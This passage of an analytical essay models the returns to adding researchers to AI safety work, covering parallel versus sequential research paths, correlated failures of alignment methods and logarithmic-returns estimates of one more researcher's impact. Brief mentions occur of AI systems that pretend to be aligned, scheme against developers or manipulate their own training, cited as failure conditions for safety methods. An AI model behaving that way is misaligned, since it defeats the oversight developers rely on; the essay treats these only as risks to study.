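The field with the ceiling looks like the better investment until it reaches 1,200 people, and after that further hiring is useless. Its funders would do better to pay for tools that raise the ceiling, such as shared software or faster ways of testing. They could not have predicted the ceiling from past data, because the field had always been below it. Trammell thinks fields have usually been below their ceilings, with a shortage of researchers holding back technology more often than a shortage of ways to use them.

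The limit may be less abrupt in practice. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that a fast-growing population of AI researchers could start with the tasks that are easiest to divide. Those added later would be left with work that is harder to divide, so λ would fall gradually as the population grew.

Trammell's main concern is what happens after AI systems take over AI research, when better software would itself enlarge the research workforce. Standard models use r, the historical returns to software research, to predict whether progress would then explode. Trammell adds the growth of P, and distinguishes three cases:

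- If P grows at least as fast as research effort, the ceiling never becomes the limiting factor and the standard prediction holds.
- If P grows more slowly than research effort but still fast enough for progress to accelerate, the explosion happens later.
- If P grows only fast enough to keep progress at a steady exponential rate, automation may raise that rate once, but progress does not go on accelerating.

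In the idea production function, with an r (λ/β) of 1.4, the ceiling P has to rise by about 64% with each doubling of software efficiency to keep growth steady. On a fixed stock of computers, each doubling also doubles the number of AI researchers, so P would have to rise by 100% per doubling to avoid slowing progress at all. If P rose by between 64% and 100%, progress would accelerate, but more slowly than the standard models predict.

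Trammell shows that more chips would not let an AI company avoid the ceiling by running every possible experiment at once. Even if each of a model's ten trillion parameters could take only two values, there would be 2 to the power of ten trillion possible models, far too many to store, let alone test. The company therefore has to choose which experiments to run, and it needs the results of earlier ones to choose well. Each training run also consists of computations that cannot start until others finish. More chips allow more runs at the same time, but only technological advances such as faster chips shorten each run.

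Coordination is the other constraint. A million AI researchers are useful only if they can make different plans, learn from one another's results and combine their work. Copies of one model can easily share code and experiment logs, so Trammell expects automation to raise the ceiling sharply, but only once. The copies could also become more intelligent, which would speed up research without adding to their number. But the higher ceiling would still be finite, and raising it further would itself require research.

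No one has measured P for AI research, let alone for AI safety. One approach in Trammell's paper is to examine past improvements to NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as quickly as possible. If most of the improvements work equally well without the others, separate teams could have found them at the same time. If many work only in combination with earlier ones, researchers probably had to find them in sequence, and adding people would have helped less.

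## Many independent attempts at an unsolved problem

Soares also argues that extra people may not bring a solution to alignment much closer, because leading alignment researchers do not "stack". If they did, a team four times as large would finish the job in about a quarter of the time. Instead, Soares wrote in 2023, each newcomer with the vision to lead research pursues a new direction. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, two of the field's early thinkers, had programmes that did not help each other, and John Wentworth's arrival sped up neither.

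Soares considers this normal for a young field. Assistants and the occasional like-minded colleague might double a leader's speed, but adding more leaders would save little time. In Soares's toy case, every leader's path succeeds, but only after 30 years, so a hundred leaders who start together produce a hundred solutions in year 30 and none before. In the earlier 1,000 researcher-year model, the field had to finish every piece of work, whereas here only one path needs to succeed.

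### How the length of the paths changes the result

Soares accepts that real paths differ in length, in which case the field has to wait only for the shortest one. Let S(t) be the chance that a path is still unfinished after t years. If n independent paths start together, the chance that all of them are unfinished is S(t)^n, and the expected wait for the first success is:

E = ∫ S(t)^n dt, from t = 0 onwards

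The table gives this wait for five cases. In each of them a single path takes 30 years on average.

| Attempts | All take 30 years | Evenly spread from 20 to 40 years | One in ten takes 12 years, the rest 32 | 15 years plus a random wait averaging 15 | Random wait averaging 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 2 | 30 | 26.7 | 28.2 | 22.5 | 15 |
| 4 | 30 | 24 | 25.1 | 18.8 | 7.5 |
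| 9 | 30 | 22 | 19.7 | 16.7 | 3.3 |
| 20 | 30 | 21 | 14.4 | 15.8 | 1.5 |

If lengths are spread evenly between 20 and 40 years, the expected wait is 20 + 20/(n + 1) years. Going from one attempt to four shortens the wait from 30 years to 24, but adding five more shortens it by only two years. The last column assumes an exponential distribution, in which an unfinished path has the same chance of success at every moment. The expected wait is then 30/n years, so doubling the attempts halves it. One reader used this case to reply to Soares that separate researchers can finish as quickly as if their efforts had added up perfectly.

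But an exponential distribution also means that someone who has worked on a path for ten years is no closer to finishing than someone who started today. This assumption fits a lucky discovery better than a long programme in which each result builds on the last. It gives absurd results for large numbers of paths, since 600 independent paths would solve alignment in 18 days on average. If every path needs at least 15 years, as in the fourth case, no number of attempts can bring the wait below 15 years.

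The amount of variation matters less than whether some paths are short. The second and third cases have almost the same standard deviation, about six years, but 20 attempts cut the wait to 21 years in one and 14.4 in the other. If nine paths in ten took 28 years and the tenth took 48, the average would still be 30 years and the standard deviation six, but the wait could never fall below 28.

The distribution of path lengths affects whom a funder should hire. If support staff can double a leader's speed, as Soares suggests, one well-supported leader finishes a 30-year path in 15 years. That is sooner than any number of unsupported leaders would finish if their paths take between 20 and 40 years. If path lengths are exponentially distributed, a second leader saves as much time on average as the support staff would. Nobody knows the distribution for alignment, because nobody has completed a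 path yet.

### The chance that any attempt works

Soares's toy case also assumes that every path leads somewhere. One critic thought it more realistic that most current directions lead almost nowhere, but that nobody can tell which until someone has looked. More researchers then raise the chance that somebody is on a good path. If each of n independent attempts works with probability p, the chance of at least one success is:

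1 − (1 − p)^n

*Time-Cost Tradeoffs in Uncertain Empirical Research Projects* (Scherer, 1966) gives the example of ten approaches that each have a 20% chance of success, which makes the chance that at least one succeeds 89%. Ten more would raise that only to 99%. If each approach has a 1% chance, though, the first ten give 9.6% and the next ten raise it to 18.2%. Returns to adding approaches are therefore close to linear while overall success is unlikely, and diminish once it becomes probable.

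A funder should pay for another approach as long as it costs less than the solution's value multiplied by the chance that only this approach works. If each approach has a 20% chance of working and a solution is worth 100 times the cost of one approach, the funder should back 14 approaches. If the solution is worth 1,000 times the cost, the number rises only to 24. Very high stakes therefore do not justify an unlimited number of attempts when each has a good chance of working.

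Success may also come in degrees. Another reader of Soares's argument reported a simulation in which the best result from a heavily skewed distribution improved roughly in proportion to the number of attempts. In a Pareto distribution, a common model of such outcomes, the expected value of the best of n attempts grows roughly as n^(1/α), where a smaller α means more extreme outliers. Doubling the attempts improves the expected best result by about 26% when α is 3 and about 88% when it is 1.1. Profits from commercial innovation are very skewed. *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) reports that the most profitable tenth of innovations accounted for 48% to 93% of profits in various samples.

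*Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests* (Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani, 2011), a study of 9,661 software contests, suggests that extra attempts help more on uncertain problems. Adding competitors made everyone try less hard, because each had a smaller chance of winning, but it also made an exceptional solution more likely. The lost effort mattered more on fairly predictable problems, while the better chance of an exceptional solution mattered more on highly uncertain ones. Alignment is clearly an uncertain problem, but the contests had short, fixed deadlines, whereas Soares is concerned about paths that take decades.

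### Attempts that fail together

These calculations assume that one attempt's failure makes no other failure more likely. Suppose instead that ten approaches depend on the same assumption, for example that researchers can read a model's goals from its internal activity, and that this assumption has a 50% chance of being true. If it is true, each approach has a 40% chance of working, and if it is false, they all fail. Each approach still has a 20% chance overall, but the chance that at least one of the ten works is only 50%, instead of 89%.

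Ten more approaches based on the same assumption would add 0.3 percentage points. A single approach that does not depend on that assumption would add ten points if it had a 20% chance of working. Even with a 1% chance, it would add half a point, more than the ten others combined. Dividing the original ten approaches between two unrelated assumptions, each with a 50% chance of being true, would raise the overall chance of success from 50% to 71%. Dividing them among five such assumptions would raise it to 85%.

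In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) examine how far existing alignment methods share weaknesses. They point out that ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time will all fail together once in ten billion times if their failures are independent, but 10% of the time if their failures always coincide. They assess seven methods against seven conditions under which a method might fail, such as sudden jumps in AI capability or models that pretend to be aligned.

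They judge that training a model on feedback from another AI and using a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model are vulnerable to the same six conditions. Training on human feedback, the standard method, is vulnerable to five of those six. Developing all three methods would therefore be closer to making one attempt than three.

Other pairs of methods are more independent. Debate, in which AI systems argue before a human judge, and representation engineering, which alters a model's internal activity, clearly share only one weakness. Both could fail if models behave well in training but generalise badly to new situations. Dung and Mai conclude that researchers should often favour a method with unusual weaknesses over one that fails less often but in the same circumstances as the rest. They base their ratings on argument rather than experiment and call the analysis exploratory.

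Shared assumptions can also make a body of evidence look stronger than it is. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives the example of ten papers that each suggest a new AI system is not scheming against its developers. If they all assume that the system cannot manipulate its own training, and it learns to do so, they will all be wrong. Anyone who counts them as ten independent pieces of evidence will be far too confident.

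Attempts that start out independent may also become more alike. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), AI agents worked on ten alignment failures and, for most of them, converged on a single type of method partway through. They had reached about four fifths of their final score before converging. A team that has found a good method has reason to refine it, but the later attempts were no longer separate chances of finding a different solution.

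Human organisations have a similar tendency. Scherer argued in 1966 that when one organisation pursues several approaches, those approaches tend to stay close to the ideas its professional leaders favour. He gave the US Air Force's early work on protecting missiles during re-entry as an example. AI safety researchers who learn from the same mentors and seek money from the same funders could easily end up with the same assumptions, and the number of independent attempts would then grow more slowly than the number of researchers.

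From this point of view, the behaviour that worries Soares has an advantage. Leaders who take little from one another's programmes cannot speed each other up much, but their attempts are less likely to all fail for the same reason.

### Side by side or one after another

Economists began studying parallel research paths during the Cold War, when the US Air Force had to choose between competing aircraft and missile designs. Scherer recounts an example that Richard Nelson published in 1961. The Air Force wants a new fighter and can test a design by building a prototype, which costs $10 million and takes 20 months. The design has a 40% chance of proving good, in which case it needs another $50 million and 20 months. Otherwise it needs another $100 million and 50 months.

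Nelson compared building one prototype with building several at once. Scherer added the option of building them one at a time and stopping at the first good one. If none is good, the Air Force completes a bad one.

| Strategy | Expected cost ($ million) | Expected time (months) |
|---|---|---|
| One prototype | 90.0 | 58.0 |
| Two side by side | 88.0 | 50.8 |
| Three side by side | 90.8 | 46.5 |
| Five side by side | 103.9 | 42.3 |
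| Up to two in turn | 84.0 | 62.8 |
| Up to three in turn | 80.4 | 65.7 |

Building two prototypes at once is cheaper and faster than building one, because the second often saves the Air Force from completing a bad design. Building up to three, one at a time, is cheaper still, because the Air Force may not need them all. Building three at once costs $10.4 million more than building them one at a time but saves 19 months, so it is the better choice if a month is worth more than about $540,000. Nelson valued each month at $1 million, which makes building three at once the best strategy.

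Nelson (1959) argues in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* that the case for parallel paths is clearest when the Air Force wants a large technical advance, does not know which approach is best, and can build prototypes cheaply compared with the whole system. In Nelson's example, building a second prototype alongside the first lowers the expected total cost by $2 million, but it would raise that cost by $18 million if each prototype cost $30 million.

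The atomic bomb project met these conditions. The US government initially backed five ways of producing the material for a bomb, each expected to cost about $100 million. Scherer notes that the order in which the five seemed most promising changed several times. In December 1941 officials regarded centrifuges as one of the two best options, but they cancelled the planned centrifuge plant less than a year later. If they had backed only their two favourites, they would have lost half of their effort.

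The need for speed also justifies paying early for things that may turn out to be useless. *Preparing for a Pandemic* (Ahuja, Athey et al., 2021) concludes that governments that want vaccines sooner should fund manufacturing capacity directly and accept most of the risk that a vaccine fails.

When researchers try approaches one after another, a success makes the remaining attempts unnecessary, and each failure can teach them something about what to try next. Combining simultaneous and successive attempts often works best. In one of Scherer's simulations, each approach had a 1% chance of success, and a solution was worth 25 times the cost of one approach each year. The most profitable one-year plan was to try 108 approaches at once, which gave a 66% chance of success. Planning up to 174 approaches over two years raised the chance to 83% and was substantially more profitable. Spreading the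 work over a third or fourth year added little more profit.

This supports another reply to Soares, that the field should explore widely first and concentrate on the most promising directions later. But if dangerous AI might arrive before there is time for a second round, the field has to make more of its attempts in parallel.

Nelson's example also depends on a test that identifies a good design after 20 months. An early test of this kind would be very valuable in alignment, because the field could start many paths and continue only the best. Without one, it has to fund most paths to completion. If the test is unreliable, more attempts also create more chances for an unsafe method to pass. Suppose 20 methods each have a 5% chance of being safe, and each unsafe method has a 5% chance of passing the test. There is then a 64% chance that at least one method is safe, and a 62% chance that at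 least one unsafe method passes. With a single method, both chances are about 5%. Checking each apparent success therefore becomes more important as the number of attempts grows.

When the difficulty of a problem is unknown, a failed attempt could mean that the approach is wrong or only that the problem is hard. Wu (2026), in *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty*, models someone who divides a fixed amount of effort among approaches that may or may not be valid. If they know how hard the problem is, they should work on each approach for a set time and never return to it. If they don't, they should alternate between starting new approaches and returning to old ones, because each new failure makes it more likely that the earlier ones were due to the problem's difficulty.

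Wu also finds that an entrepreneur who receives only part of the value of success spends too long on each approach and starts too few new ones. Research leaders who have built their careers on one programme may have similar reasons to persist with it.

### Other replies to Soares

Some critics argue that research programmes help each other more than Soares allows. Even failed work shows newcomers which obvious ideas others have already examined. One critic compared the programmes to two teams digging a tunnel from opposite ends, who may not meet until late in the work.

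Learning from earlier work does not always bring the first success forward. If all paths take 30 years, a newcomer who starts in year ten finishes first only if earlier work saves them more than ten years. The gain is more certain when researchers already on a path use one another's results. If this saved each of them a fifth of the work, a 30-year path would take 24 years, the same as making four attempts in the evenly spread case. Soares doubts that the leaders' programmes benefit from one another in this way, and nobody has measured it.

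Other critics blame incentives. In most academic fields, researchers find it hard to publish work that ignores what others have done. One critic thought that the online forums where much alignment research appears instead reward people for inventing their own frameworks. The critic argued that researchers could have understood predictive AI systems several years sooner if they had built on the work of the neuroscientist Karl Friston. Another critic complained of almost the opposite, that many newcomers have their own ideas but believe they must fit into someone else's programme to get paid. Both critics could be right if established leaders are free to ignore one another but junior researchers are not.

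If incentives are the cause, funders could change them by paying for literature reviews, replications and projects that combine two programmes. Soares tried several ways to get people capable of leading research to work in the same direction, and none worked. His failures are some evidence of a deeper cause, but they are only one person's experience. A critic replied that a good researcher is not necessarily a good manager, and should expect many failures before learning to coordinate a group.

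The same critic objected to the standard that Soares had set. Nobody expects a million people to build a nuclear power station 1,000 times faster than 1,000 people can. Finishing in a quarter of the time with four times the staff requires a λ of 1, which is higher than the values researchers usually choose. Alignment is therefore not unusual among research fields if adding people speeds it up less than proportionally.

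But Soares's claim is stronger than that. If paths take between 20 and 40 years, going from one leader to four makes the first success arrive only 1.25 times as fast. That is equivalent to a λ of 0.16, below the lowest value in the debate about λ. If every path took 30 years, λ would be zero.

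## Logarithmic returns and estimates for one more safety researcher

Nobody knows how much work it will take to make advanced AI safe, even to within a factor of ten. In a series of essays for the Global Priorities Project in 2014 and 2015, Owen Cotton-Barratt modeled this kind of uncertainty by treating a problem's difficulty as equally likely to fall in any order of magnitude. He showed that, under this assumption, each doubling of the total effort spent on the problem adds the same chance of success, a pattern called logarithmic returns.

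### A single problem of unknown difficulty

Cotton-Barratt treats difficulty as a threshold, D. Effort below D achieves nothing, and effort that reaches D solves the whole problem. A funder who has no idea of D's order of magnitude should think it as likely to lie between 1,000 and 10,000 researcher-years as between 10,000 and 100,000. If x is the least effort that might be enough and y is the most that might be necessary, the chance that z researcher-years will solve the problem is:

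chance of success = log(z/x) / log(y/x)

Doubling z adds log 2 to the numerator whatever the value of z, so every doubling raises the chance by the same amount. If D lies between 1,000 and 1,000,000 researcher-years, a doubling adds log 2 / log 1,000, or about 10 percentage points.

| Total effort (researcher-years) | Chance of success | Added by one more researcher-year (chances in a million) |
|---|---|---|
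| 1,000 | 0% | 145 |
| 2,000 | 10% | 72 |
| 4,000 | 20% | 36 |
| 8,000 | 30% | 18 |
| 32,000 | 50% | 4.5 |
| 128,000 | 70% | 1.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 100% | 0.14 |

The last column is the marginal return, 1/(z · ln(y/x)), which halves each time z doubles. Going from 1,000 researcher-years to 2,000 adds as much as going from 500,000 to a million.

The width of the range affects the result less than one might expect. If the problem could take up to a billion researcher-years, each doubling still adds 5 points. Cotton-Barratt suggests a test for whether someone is ignorant enough to use the rule: no tenfold range should have more than a 30% chance of containing D. The example narrowly fails, at 33%. Widening the range enough to pass would reduce the gain from each doubling to 9 points.

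A funder should expect these percentages before any work begins. If the field has already spent z researcher-years without success, D must be higher than z, and the chance that one more researcher-year solves the problem becomes 1/(z · ln(y/z)). The next doubling has a 12.5% chance of success after 4,000 researcher-years of failure and a 30% chance after 100,000.

In this model, a longer record of failure makes the next doubling more promising. That seems odd, and it happens only because the model sets an upper limit of a million researcher-years on the effort needed. Cotton-Barratt also considers a Pareto distribution, which has no upper limit. Under that distribution, the next doubling has the same chance of success no matter how long the field has failed.

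Some problems have no solution. A reader raised this in response to *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, the first essay in the series, and Cotton-Barratt replied that a funder can multiply the value of working on a problem by the chance that it is solvable. That chance falls as failures accumulate. If it starts at 50% in the example, it drops to 25% after 100,000 researcher-years of failure, and the next doubling of effort then has a 7.5% chance of success instead of 30%.

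### What doubling the staff adds

The rule applies to a field's cumulative effort, which doesn't double when its staff doubles. McAleese's growth curve implies about 3,000 researcher-years of technical safety work from 2010 to 2025, so 4,000 is a convenient hypothetical total for the end of 2026. The next table compares a constant staff of 600 from that point with a constant staff of 1,200, using the same range of difficulty.

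| Years from now | Total effort with 600 staff | Total effort with 1,200 staff | Doublings gained | Percentage points gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,600 | 5,200 | 0.18 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 7,000 | 10,000 | 0.51 | 5.2 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 16,000 | 0.68 | 6.8 |
| 20 | 16,000 | 28,000 | 0.81 | 8.1 |

After five years, the extra 600 people have added about half a doubling, or 5 points. The gain is 6.5 points if the funder also takes into account that the first 4,000 researcher-years did not solve the problem. Even after 20 years, the extra people have added well short of a full doubling, because both fields started with the same 4,000 researcher-years.

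This calculation treats all researcher-years as equal. If overlapping work reduces λ to 0.75, the five-year gain falls from 5.2 points to 3.7, and training delays would reduce it further.

An extra researcher-year also adds more to the chance of success if dangerous AI arrives sooner, because it is a larger proportion of the field's total effort. The field will have spent 7,000 researcher-years if dangerous AI arrives in five years and 16,000 if it arrives in 20, so an extra one adds 2.3 times as much in the five-year case. For people who are already trained, this is a reason to put extra weight on the possibility that AI arrives soon.

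Many problems have no deadline, and extra effort just brings the solution forward. For these, Cotton-Barratt derives a formula for the benefit of each extra dollar:

benefit per dollar ≈ B · p / (R · ln(y/z))

B is the value of having the solution one year earlier, R is current annual spending, and p is the chance of success by the time total spending reaches y. The formula assumes that spending grows at a steady rate and that other funders don't react to the extra dollar. In the essay's example, nuclear fusion receives $5 billion a year, a solution is worth $1,000 billion a year, and there is a 50% chance of success by the time total spending reaches 100 times what it is now. Each extra dollar then brings about $22 of benefit.

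Difficulty enters this formula only through a logarithm. If one funder thinks a problem needs ten times the work done so far and another thinks it needs a million times as much, their estimates differ only by a factor of six. Cotton-Barratt concludes that difficulty often matters less than the size of the benefit or the amount of existing work. This conclusion doesn't apply to a problem that is almost certainly impossible, or that nobody could solve soon, and it fits AI safety imperfectly because a solution that arrives after a catastrophe is worth nothing.

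### From one problem to a whole field

In a second essay, Cotton-Barratt extends the rule to a field with many separate problems. The extension assumes that the problems' difficulties are spread fairly evenly over several orders of magnitude, that harder problems are not systematically more or less valuable, and that no single discovery is worth far more than the rest.

Suppose a field has equal numbers of problems that take about 100 researcher-years and about 1,000. Solving the harder group takes ten times as much work as the easier group but yields roughly the same total benefit. Benefit therefore grows by a similar amount with each tenfold increase in effort, and by a similar, smaller amount with each doubling.

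For a single problem, the logarithmic curve describes only the expected result, because the actual result is nothing until the problem is completely solved. In a field with many problems, actual results should roughly follow the curve, so a funder could see steady progress with each doubling of effort. Someone funding a single problem may see no success for many doublings and still have been right to continue.

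The results also depend on which problems researchers tackle first. Researchers who know how difficult each problem is can start with the easiest, while those who don't know may as well spread their effort equally over all of them. Cotton-Barratt tested spreading effort equally over 100 equally valuable problems. The easiest takes one unit of effort and each one after that takes 5% more than the last, so the hardest takes 125. The following table adds the results for researchers who start with the easiest.

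| Effort so far | Solved, equal effort on all | Cost of the next solution | Solved, easiest first | Cost of the next solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 16 | 9 | 49 | 11 |
| 1,000 | 58 | 34 | 80 | 50 |
| 2,000 | 81 | 47 | 94 | 98 |

Under the logarithmic rule, the marginal return after 1,000 units of effort should be a fifth of what it was after 200, and it should halve between 1,000 and 2,000 units. With equal effort on all the problems, the return after 1,000 units is about a quarter of what it was after 200, and it falls by a factor of only 1.4 between 1,000 and 2,000. Returns diminish more slowly than the rule predicts because each solution leaves fewer problems to share the remaining effort. With 200 problems, the return falls by a factor of 1.9 between 1,000 and 2,000 units, close to the predicted halving. Cotton-Barratt suspects that the slower decline comes mostly from the model,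 since more work in real fields usually raises more questions.

The table also shows the value of knowing which problems are easy. Researchers who start with the easiest solve 49 problems with 200 units of effort, while those who spread their effort equally need about 730 units, or 3.6 times as much, to solve the same 49.

### Where the rule fails

The rule does not hold at the start or end of a field. In the example, the fifteenth-easiest problem takes only twice as much effort as the easiest, so researchers who begin with the easiest problems get nearly constant returns at first. Once researchers have solved all the problems in a field, more effort adds nothing.

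The assumption of logarithmic returns also fails when one discovery accounts for most of a field's value. If aligning superhuman AI is worth far more than everything else in AI safety put together, the field's results will jump when somebody succeeds, and progress on smaller problems will be weak evidence of how close that is. Soares's view of alignment is closer to this case. People who expect AI to cause many separate kinds of harm have more reason to expect steady returns.

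A funder may also know something about how difficult the problem is. In one of Cotton-Barratt's examples, a task has an unpredictable part and a routine part that always takes 1,000 units of effort, so the first 999 units cannot finish it, however easy the unpredictable part is. In another, researchers know a slow method that takes 100,000 units but hope to find a quicker one. Effort below that level brings roughly logarithmic returns from the chance of finding a shortcut, and the chance of success then jumps when the total reaches 100,000.

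How well real fields follow the rule depends on what counts as a result. In *Rescher's Principle of Decreasing Marginal Returns of Scientific Research*, Wagner-Döbler (2001) tested a similar rule by the philosopher Nicholas Rescher on nineteenth-century mathematics and physics. The data fitted logarithmic returns except in the early phases of each discipline, where a square-root law seemed to fit better. Under a square-root law, doubling the effort multiplies the results by about 1.4, so each doubling adds more than the last. AI safety is young enough that the square-root law could fit it better too.

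Wagner-Döbler measured effort by the number of people in a discipline and results by the number of first-rate contributors. The relationship between the two fluctuated strongly, so even a good long-run fit would be a poor guide to the next few years. Counts of new formulas, theorems and axioms in mathematics showed constant or increasing returns instead.

*Part 4* of Cotton-Barratt's series cites data on drug approvals, among other things, to support the rule. Bloom and colleagues found that drug approvals stayed level even as research effort grew, which fits the rule. If effort grows exponentially, total effort doubles at regular intervals, and logarithmic returns predict about the same number of discoveries in each interval. As with λ, though, steady growth can't show what a sudden doubling would do.

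### Published estimates for AI safety

A career-impact model posted in 2022 on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, estimated what one person could achieve by working on AI safety. Its inputs included the chance of highly capable AI by various dates, the chance that it would be misaligned, and a 10% chance that alignment researchers would then prevent disaster. The model divided that 10% by the expected number of researchers to estimate each researcher's contribution.

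A commenter pointed out that this gives the average contribution rather than the marginal one. A field of 500 people should have much more than half as good a chance of preventing disaster as a field of 1,000. Suppose 1,000 people have a 10% chance and 500 would have had an 8% chance. Each person then contributes 100 in a million on average, but under logarithmic returns the next person adds only about 29 in a million. The model's creator then added a correction based on how much the user thinks halving the field would reduce its chances.

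The same commenter suggested that the next doubling of cumulative effort might reduce the risk by 5% to 10% of its current level. At 5%, one doubling would reduce a 20% risk of catastrophe to 19%. In the earlier comparison, five years with 1,200 staff instead of 600 added about half a doubling. On these figures, that would remove between 2.6% and 5.3% of the risk, or about 0.5 to 1 percentage points if the risk would otherwise be 20%.

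*Microdooms averted by working on AI safety*, an EA Forum post from 2023, defines a microdoom as a one-in-a-million chance of existential catastrophe. It compares three models:

- In the logarithmic model, a workforce of 100,000 would reduce the risk by 20 percentage points. With 350 people already in the field, one more career averts 49 microdooms.
- In the linear model, going from 350 people to 10,000 reduces the risk by 10 points, and each extra career averts 10 microdooms.
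- In the Pareto model, the existing 350 people reduce the risk by 10 points between them, and a tenth of them account for 90% of the effect. The mean is 286 microdooms each, but the median is only 31.

The first figure is out of date because, under logarithmic returns, an extra person's contribution is inversely proportional to the size of the field. That contribution falls to 29 microdooms with 600 people already in the field, and to 16 with 1,100. The Pareto model divides up the effect of the existing field, so it has the same error of treating the average contribution as the marginal one. However, its mean is higher than the contribution of someone at the 90th percentile, which shows how much depends on who joins.

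The logarithmic model implies that each doubling of the workforce reduces the risk by about 1.2 percentage points, or 6% of a 20% risk. The 6% is within the commenter's range of 5% to 10%, but both are guesses, so the agreement is weak evidence.

*What is the expected value of working on AI safety?* (2026), by an undergraduate choosing a career, builds a more detailed calculator around the commenter's figure of 5%. It concludes that a new graduate who works on AI safety does as much good as by giving about $5 million a year to the global health charities that the evaluator GiveWell recommends. The calculator's inputs vary greatly in quality.

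| Input | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in risk per doubling of effort | 5% | An online comment |
| Chance of AI catastrophe | 0.75% | A mistaken attribution to a forecasting group |
| Share of the graduate's work that nobody else would have done | 30% | Judgement |
| Size of the field | 1,100 people | McAleese's estimates from staff lists |
| Output of a new researcher | 30% of the average | Output data on Norwegian academics, plus an assumption about juniors |
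| People at stake | 90 billion | UN birth figures, plus assumptions about later extinction risks |
| Cost of saving a life through donations | $4,000 | GiveWell's estimates of $3,000 to $5,500 |

A member of the forecasting group Samotsvety pointed out that the group's actual estimate of the risk in 2022 was 25%, which would make the benefit of safety work about 33 times as large. The post now carries a warning that other numbers in it are probably wrong too, and that it only illustrates what a set of sceptical assumptions implies. The student also looked for evidence on how much research reduces the risk and found none. The calculator therefore has better data for the comparison with charity than for the figures that matter most for hiring, which are judgements.

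All these models also assume that more safety research reduces the risk. One commenter on the calculator believed that much past safety research had done harm by making AI easier to commercialise and so speeding up its development. The student suggested allowing for this by assuming a 90% chance that a doubling reduces the risk by 10% and a 10% chance that it raises the risk by 10%. The expected reduction is then 8%, or 4% if the chance of harm is 30%. An organisation unsure whether its work helps may therefore gain more from finding out than from hiring.

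Economists have built more formal models, but they too have to assume how well the work succeeds. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, asks what share of national income should go towards preventing an AI catastrophe. (This is Charles Jones, Bloom's co-author.) In the model, the risk that remains after spending x is:

δ(x) = (1 − φ) · δ₀ + φ · δ₀ · e^(−αNx)

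δ₀ is the risk without any spending, φ is the share of it that spending can remove, N is the number of people who each spend x, and α sets how effective the spending is. Jones's baseline is a 1% risk, half of it removable. Spending an entire year's national income would eliminate half of the removable part. With these values, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of income every year for a decade. Jones varies the assumptions widely and finds that spending at least 1% is usually worthwhile, even if future generations count for nothing.

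Jones's formula gives almost constant returns while spending is low. Spending 1% of income for ten years removes 6.7% of the removable risk, and spending 2% removes 12.9%. The logarithmic rule gives very high returns to the first researchers and much lower returns to later ones, so the two estimates differ greatly for a small field. If a researcher-year costs $300,000 and the US economy produces $28 trillion a year, the commenter's figure of 5% per doubling makes one more researcher-year about 5,000 times as valuable as Jones's baseline does for the same 1% risk. Jones chose the formula to study spending on the scale of a national economy, so it is of little use in deciding whether a field of 600 should hire another person. But the gap shows how much an estimate can depend on the shape of the curve, which nobody has measured for AI safety.

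The shape of the returns curve may also change as the field grows. Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* models when funders should spend and concludes that they should probably spend more now. It lists its assumption that diminishing returns stay constant over time as a critical limitation.

### Whether reasoning can beat logarithmic returns

A blind search produces logarithmic returns. Suppose a solution consists of ten choices, each with ten options, and researchers find out only at the end whether every choice was right. They then have ten billion combinations to try. Each extra choice multiplies the work by ten, so doubling the effort lets them handle only about 0.3 more choices. If good judgement rules out all but two options for each choice, the number of combinations drops to 1,024. Returns are still logarithmic, but each doubling of effort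 now lets them handle one more choice.

If the researchers can check each choice before moving on to the next, ten choices take at most 100 trials and 20 choices take at most 200, so twice the effort settles twice as many choices. A participant in an online discussion about the returns to longer reasoning similarly argued that science advances at a linear pace, at least on problems people can solve, because researchers reduce hard problems to simpler ones and build on the results.

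The same participant added that a problem that reduces to simpler ones was not so difficult after all. This makes the argument compatible with Cotton-Barratt's. Before starting, a funder can't tell whether a problem will take 100 trials or ten billion, so the expected returns to effort may still be logarithmic. Cotton-Barratt also warns that nearly all of a problem's difficulty may lie in one part, in which case solving the other parts makes little progress toward a solution. Checking each step is valuable mainly because it can save more work than any plausible increase in staff could do. In conceptual work, which researchers judge mainly by argument, a mistake in an early step may be hard to notice until much later.

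AI models that reason for longer before answering provide some ambiguous evidence. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* examines charts that plot benchmark scores against the computing power a model uses, on a scale where each step multiplies the computing power. Scores often rise in a nearly straight line on these charts, which means returns are logarithmic, although scores must level off as they approach 100%.

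Brute force can produce the same line. A question that a model answers correctly once in 1,000 tries takes about 1,000 tries to solve. If the questions on a benchmark are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from one try to a million, and there is a way to recognise a correct answer, each doubling of the number of tries will solve about the same number of extra questions. This is a small version of Cotton-Barratt's field of many problems. The chart alone can't confirm that o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, did better than brute force, but Forethought guesses that it did, because otherwise it would be hard to explain why o1 took so long to develop.

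## Experiments with many AI agents doing research at once

Experiments with AI agents can directly test the returns to research effort. A human field has only one history, in which its workforce and knowledge grow together, so nobody can observe what twice as many people would have achieved. With AI agents, an experimenter can give the same problem to groups of one, ten or 1,000, with the same starting knowledge and the same number of hours. If the agents are copies of one model, they are equally able and adding more requires no extra training. Any fall in output per agent as the group grows then has to come from overlapping work, coordination, waiting or a shortage of computing power.

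These experiments can also measure λ, the exponent for the effect of extra workers at one moment, without anyone having to choose a unit of progress. In the idea production function, the time that a fixed workforce needs to reach a given result is proportional to N^(−λ). So if n times as many agents reach the same result k times sooner:

λ = log k / log n

For instance, if ten times as many agents finish in a fifth of the time, λ is 0.7. β drops out because both groups solve the same problem from the same starting point. The formula requires the time each group took to reach the same result, but most published studies focus on scores at a deadline.

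### Nine agents on an alignment problem

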